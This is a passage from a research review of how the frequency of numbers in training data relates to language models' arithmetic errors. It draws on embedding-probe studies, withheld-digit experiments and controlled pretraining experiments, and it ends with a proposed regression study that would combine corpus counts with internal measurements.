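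The researchers then withheld each of the other digits in turn, using the model trained on filtered text. The model did best when the withheld digit was 4, 5 or 6 and worst when it was 0, 1 or 9. The table shows the model's most common errors. The middle columns cover problems that contain the withheld digit, and the last two cover problems whose answer is that digit.

| Withheld digit | Treated as | Share of errors | Answered instead | Share of errors |
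|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 41% | −1 | 59% |
| 1 | 3 | 59% | 0 | 35% |
| 2 | 3 | 76% | 3 | 71% |
| 3 | 4 | 70% | 4 | 76% |
| 4 | 5 | 79% | 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 6 | 80% | 6 | 52% |
| 6 | 5 | 79% | 5 | 65% |
| 7 | 6 | 89% | 8 | 51% |
| 8 | 7 | 88% | 9 | 69% |
| 9 | 6 | 53% | 8 | 66% |

For example, a model that had never seen 5 as an operand would usually answer 5 + 3 with 9, as if the problem were 6 + 3. In most of these errors, the model uses the wrong value for one digit but does the arithmetic correctly. It is probably not confusing stored problems, because there are more than 50,000 possible problems with four non-zero digits and the training set had only 10,000 problems.

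The model most often treated each withheld operand, except 5, as a digit nearer the middle of the range. It seems to handle an unfamiliar digit as if it were a typical one, which would explain why it did worst at the ends. The researchers similarly suggest that the model can interpolate between digits it knows but cannot extrapolate beyond them. In support, they found that a withheld digit's vector resembled those of more other digits when it was near the middle of the range. The error figures come from a single training run per digit, so the exact percentages could change.

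Both main accounts of the mechanism predict the failure on zero, so it is not evidence for one over the other. It is also weak evidence about long numbers, whose digits are all familiar.

### A few examples of the missing number

Adding examples with zero to the training set improved accuracy quickly. The model first trained on filtered text got more than 60% of the test problems right when 64 of the 10,000 training problems included zero, and more than 90% when 1,024 did. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer of these examples than a model with no language training to reach the same accuracy (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%).

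This is causal evidence that a number's frequency affects accuracy, because the researchers set the frequency themselves and tested every version on the same kind of problem. But the experiment differs from the GPT-J counts in two ways. Every added example was a new arithmetic problem, whereas most occurrences of 23 in the Pile have nothing to do with arithmetic. Adding examples also increased the variety of problems along with the number of occurrences. The models went through the training set about 160 times, so 64 examples amounted to roughly 10,000 exposures. Repeating a single example 10,000 times would probably have taught them much less.

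### How frequency could work without stored answers

The studies of frequency and the studies of internals would fit together if frequency affects how well a model learns the parts of its mechanism. The hypothesis has three steps:

1. Each time a number occurs in the training text, training can adjust the number's vector and the neurons that respond to it. A frequent number gets more of these adjustments.
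2. More adjustments make the vector more precise and the neurons' rules more reliable.
3. Calculations with that number therefore come out right more often.

On this view, a model could be more accurate on 24 than on 23 without having stored a single product of either.

A modest difference in frequency could have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose that training places each number on a line with some random error, and that the typical error halves when the number occurs four times as often, as it would for an average of independent measurements. The model adds the two positions and rounds to the nearest whole number, so the answer is wrong if the total is off by more than 0.5 in either direction. If 24 occurs four times as often as 23, the standard deviation of the error might be 0.2 for 24 and 0.4 for 23. If the other number were placed exactly, the model would get about 1% of sums with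 24 wrong and 21% of sums with 23.

The same picture may explain why GPT-J can add numbers that it fails to multiply. If the model's position for 23 is off by 0.1, the sum 23 + 18 is off by only 0.1, but the product 23 × 18 is off by 1.8. Real models don't represent numbers only as points on a line, so this example illustrates the hypothesis but isn't evidence for it.

### Does frequency make number vectors more precise?

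Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, altered in different ways, to find out where periodic number features come from. They tested whether a classifier could use a number's embedding to predict its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

| Change to the training text | Remainders readable from the embeddings? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
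| At most eight numbers in each sequence | Yes |
| At most two numbers in each sequence | Much less well for 5 and 10 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another text | Substantially less well |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies unchanged | No better than chance |

The last row matters most for the hypothesis because it shows that frequency alone is not enough. Every number was as frequent as before, but the numbers around it and the words next to it no longer carried any information about its value, and the model learned no usable remainders. A number also has to occur in contexts that provide such information, such as a list of consecutive pages or a price beside a quantity. A count of all occurrences is at best a rough measure of how often a number appears in such contexts, so a model may learn one number better than another that is equally frequent.

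The experiment examined number vectors and did not test arithmetic. It also compared whole training sets, so it doesn't show whether rare numbers have less precise vectors than common ones within the same model.

Kadlčík and colleagues applied the wave-based probes to number embeddings. In Llama 3 1B, which has separate tokens for 0 to 999, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The first two are surely among the most common numbers in any text, yet the probe correctly read hundreds of much rarer ones. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis.

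The probe's results don't refute the idea that rare numbers have less precise vectors, because the probe counts a vector as correct whenever it is closer to the right number than to any other. A rare number's vector could be less precise and still pass. The probe's failure on 0, the first number, may also come from the method. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, a later paper from the same group, used a similar probe on ordered words, and its only errors on days and months were on the first item, Monday or January. A better test would measure how far each vector lies from the wave pattern and compare that distance with how often the number appears in the training data.

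Research on factual knowledge gives stronger support, by analogy, for a link between frequency and internal structure. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* examined 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, in GPT-J and two OLMo models. For some kinds, a single linear formula approximates how the model gets from any subject to its answer. To test a formula, the researchers used it to edit a subject's vector and checked whether the answer changed as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar".

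Success at this test rose with the average number of times that subjects and answers occurred together in the training data ($r$ = 0.82). It was consistently high once that average passed a threshold:

| Model | Average joint occurrences |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

The threshold was the same early and late in training, which suggests that the number of occurrences matters more than how long the model has trained.

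Facts differ from sums because a model can't calculate who plays the trumpet. The thresholds are also hard to apply to single numbers, because even the rarer operands in the GPT-J study occur millions of times, far above 2,000. If number vectors had a similar threshold, all the operands in that study would have passed it, though many combinations of an operand and its product could still fall below it.

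There is less evidence on rules. The study that followed rule neurons through Pythia's training did not compare common numbers with rare ones, and neither did the one that gave GPT-2-small pretrained embeddings.

### Do imprecise vectors cause arithmetic errors?

Kadlčík and colleagues also tested the third step. They gave eight models addition problems with operands from 1 to 499 and subtraction problems with operands from 1 to 999, without solved examples. For six of the models, they then checked how many wrong answers involved an operand that the probe had misread.

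| Model | Addition errors | Of these, with a misread operand | Subtraction errors | Of these, with a misread operand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.2% | 39.1% | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.1% | 21.3% | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.2% | 41.2% | 0.2% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.01% | 0.0% |

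In every model in the table, most errors involve only operands that the probe read correctly. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that precision explains a large portion of the errors.

These shares are hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of all problems contain a misread number. For Llama 3 1B, one can calculate this from the four numbers it misreads. Only one of them, 4, is in the range for addition, and it appears in 0.4% of the possible sums. Those sums account for 4.6% of the errors, which implies that the model gets about 30% of sums with a 4 wrong, compared with 2.6% of all sums.

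In subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 are in range and appear in 0.6% of problems, but those problems account for only 0.4% of the errors. The same model with the same vectors therefore gives opposite results for addition and subtraction. Perhaps the model is bad at adding 4 for a reason unrelated to the vector for 4, such as how it handles single-digit operands in the prompt. An imprecise vector may also cause fewer errors in subtraction than in addition.

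Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers until the probe read them correctly. In additions that had one of these numbers as an operand or answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. In multiplications it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is direct evidence that imprecise vectors cause some errors, but about three quarters of the addition errors remained, and the test covered only four numbers in one model. OLMo 2 32B is a clearer exception, because it gets only 0.05% of additions wrong even though its embeddings hardly follow the wave pattern.

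*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* suggests that many of the remaining errors arise in the processing between the operands and the answer. Its probes could read the operands accurately at nearly every layer, which means a model often has the right operands and still makes a mistake. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing one layer raised multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%, so some of the errors must have come from this processing.

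The researchers also used probes to look for the correct product inside the model. A probe at some layer could read it in 74% of the multiplications the model got right, but in only 26% of those it got wrong. Counting a success at any layer gives the probes many chances, so even 26% may be too high.

In a further test, the researchers moved internal states towards a vector that the probe would read as the correct result:

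$$h' = \alpha h + (1 - \alpha)\, e_y$$

Here $h$ is the original state, $e_y$ is the vector for the correct result $y$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original state to keep. With the best layer and value of $\alpha$, this change corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, which shows that the model's answers depend partly on these wave-like features. But the researchers had to supply the correct answer, so the test does not show that an imprecise operand caused the error.

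The third step therefore holds for some errors. If frequency affects accuracy mainly through the mechanism, much of its effect probably comes through the later calculation. Nobody has compared common and rare numbers at that stage.

### Frequency as a preference for common answers

Frequency could also affect a model's answers without improving its calculations. When the calculation doesn't clearly favor one answer, the model may output the one that appeared more often in its training data.

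Shao and colleagues found signs of this in arithmetic. They scored every MLP neuron by how strongly it favours each digit, then added up the scores for each digit. The totals had a correlation of 0.949 with the frequency of the digits in the OLMo 2 corpus. However, with only ten digits, almost any preference that declines from small digits to large ones would give a high correlation.

Removing the neurons that most favour the digit 1 corrected Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 5.05% of all test problems on simple equations. But accuracy rose by only 0.68 percentage points, so the model must have got wrong about 4.4% of the problems that it had previously answered correctly. Shao and colleagues say they do not claim that the training data cause the bias; showing that would require changing the data.

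Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, though for a task that involves no written arithmetic. They trained 163-million-parameter models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The training text was mostly natural, with a small share of artificial sentences that stated the right answer.

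They fitted a regression at regular intervals to predict the model's choice from how often each country had occurred so far, which country the question named first, and how large the countries really were. They then removed one predictor at a time and measured how much the regression's accuracy fell. A larger fall meant that the predictor did more to explain the model's behaviour at that point.

The models first chose the more frequent country, then tended to choose by position in the question, and finally learned to compare the sizes. They never reached the last stage with 0.01% artificial sentences or none, and they skipped the middle stage with 1%. They could also compare pairs of countries that the artificial sentences had left out, so they had not just memorised the comparisons.

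When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the preference for frequent countries became much weaker. When they balanced the artificial sentences too, the preference nearly disappeared, and the models learned the real comparison soonest. This is causal evidence that unequal frequencies can slow learning, although balancing the mentions also changed what the text was about. Models trained on natural frequencies still did better, even late in training, when the right answer was the more common country.

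The largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, went through similar stages on natural text. At its first public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. In eight of these, the model had to choose the smaller or earlier item, and the more frequent one is usually wrong.

Comparing countries is only an analogy for adding numbers, since a comparison question contains both possible answers. But it shows that the effect of frequency can change as a model learns, so a correlation measured at one checkpoint may not hold at another. It also suggests a way to distinguish two effects of frequency in arithmetic. If rare operands have poorly learned vectors, errors should increase as the operands become rarer. If the model is biased toward common answers, errors should be most likely when a nearby wrong answer is more common than the right one.

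### Testing both kinds of evidence on the same problems

No published study appears to have used both corpus counts and internal measurements to predict which individual arithmetic problems a model will solve. Shao and colleagues come closest, but they compare totals for ten digits rather than individual problems.

Such a study needs a model with public training data and a moderate error rate. OLMo 2 1B would suit addition. At the error rate Kadlčík and colleagues found, it would get wrong about 55,000 of the 249,001 sums of two whole numbers from 1 to 499. GPT-J would suit multiplication, and researchers already know more about its circuits. Pythia has the checkpoints needed to follow learning over time.

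Counting how often numbers appear together in the training data is feasible. The study of factual knowledge used an existing index of the Pile for GPT-J and a new tool for OLMo. The tool tracked about 10,000 terms through some two trillion tokens in roughly a day on 900 processors, and a study of arithmetic would have only about a thousand numbers to track. However, the tool counts two terms as occurring together if they appear anywhere in the same training sequence, which common numbers would very often do by chance. A limit of five words, as in the original GPT-J counts, would be more informative.

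A regression could then estimate the probability $p$ that the model solves a given problem:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_D D + \beta_F F + \beta_M M$$

$D$ stands for the problem's difficulty, including the size of the numbers, trailing zeros and carries. $F$ stands for the frequencies of the operands, the answer and their combinations. $M$ stands for internal measurements, such as the distance of each operand's vector from the wave pattern and the strength of the neurons whose rules apply. Each letter stands for several variables, each with its own coefficient.

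The internal measurements should exclude the model's state just before it answers, because a probe could read the answer from that state. For the same reason, researchers should estimate the strength of the rule neurons on other problems.

Researchers would fit the regression with and without each group of variables, as Chan and colleagues did, and compare the predictions on new problems, which should contain operands that the regression has not seen. Otherwise, the regression could learn from some problems that 87 is difficult and apply this to others, without using frequency or the model's internals.

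| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither frequency nor internals improve on difficulty | Common numbers are simply easier |
| Frequency helps, but not once internals are included | Frequency works through the precision of vectors and rules |
| The answer's frequency still helps | The model prefers common answers |
| The joint frequency of operands and answer still helps | The model has stored some results |

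The second result would be hard to obtain even if the hypothesis were true. If the internal measurements are inexact, frequency will still add some information about the precision they missed. Frequency and the internal measurements may also overlap so much that a regression cannot separate them. For facts, measurements of OLMo-7B's linear formulas were enough to predict how often an answer such as "The Beatles" occurred in the training data, to within a factor of ten, about 70% of the time.

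Researchers could use Pythia's checkpoints to check the order of events. If the hypothesis is right, a number's vector and rules should improve after the model has seen the number often enough, and accuracy should improve after that. If accuracy improves before the vector and rules do, something else must be responsible.

The most convincing test would again change the training data. Researchers could choose 50 numbers at random from 100 that are similar in size, roundness and frequency. They would then continue training from a late checkpoint with extra text that mentions those 50 in ordinary contexts, such as page numbers and prices, but never in calculations. A control model would get the same text with the numbers shuffled, which keeps their frequency but removes the information about their values.

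If accuracy improved only with the informative text, stored answers could not be the reason, because the text contained none. The researchers could then copy the 50 improved embeddings into the original model. If this reproduced most of the improvement, frequency would have worked through the embeddings. If it reproduced little, the researchers would have to look for the change in the later layers.
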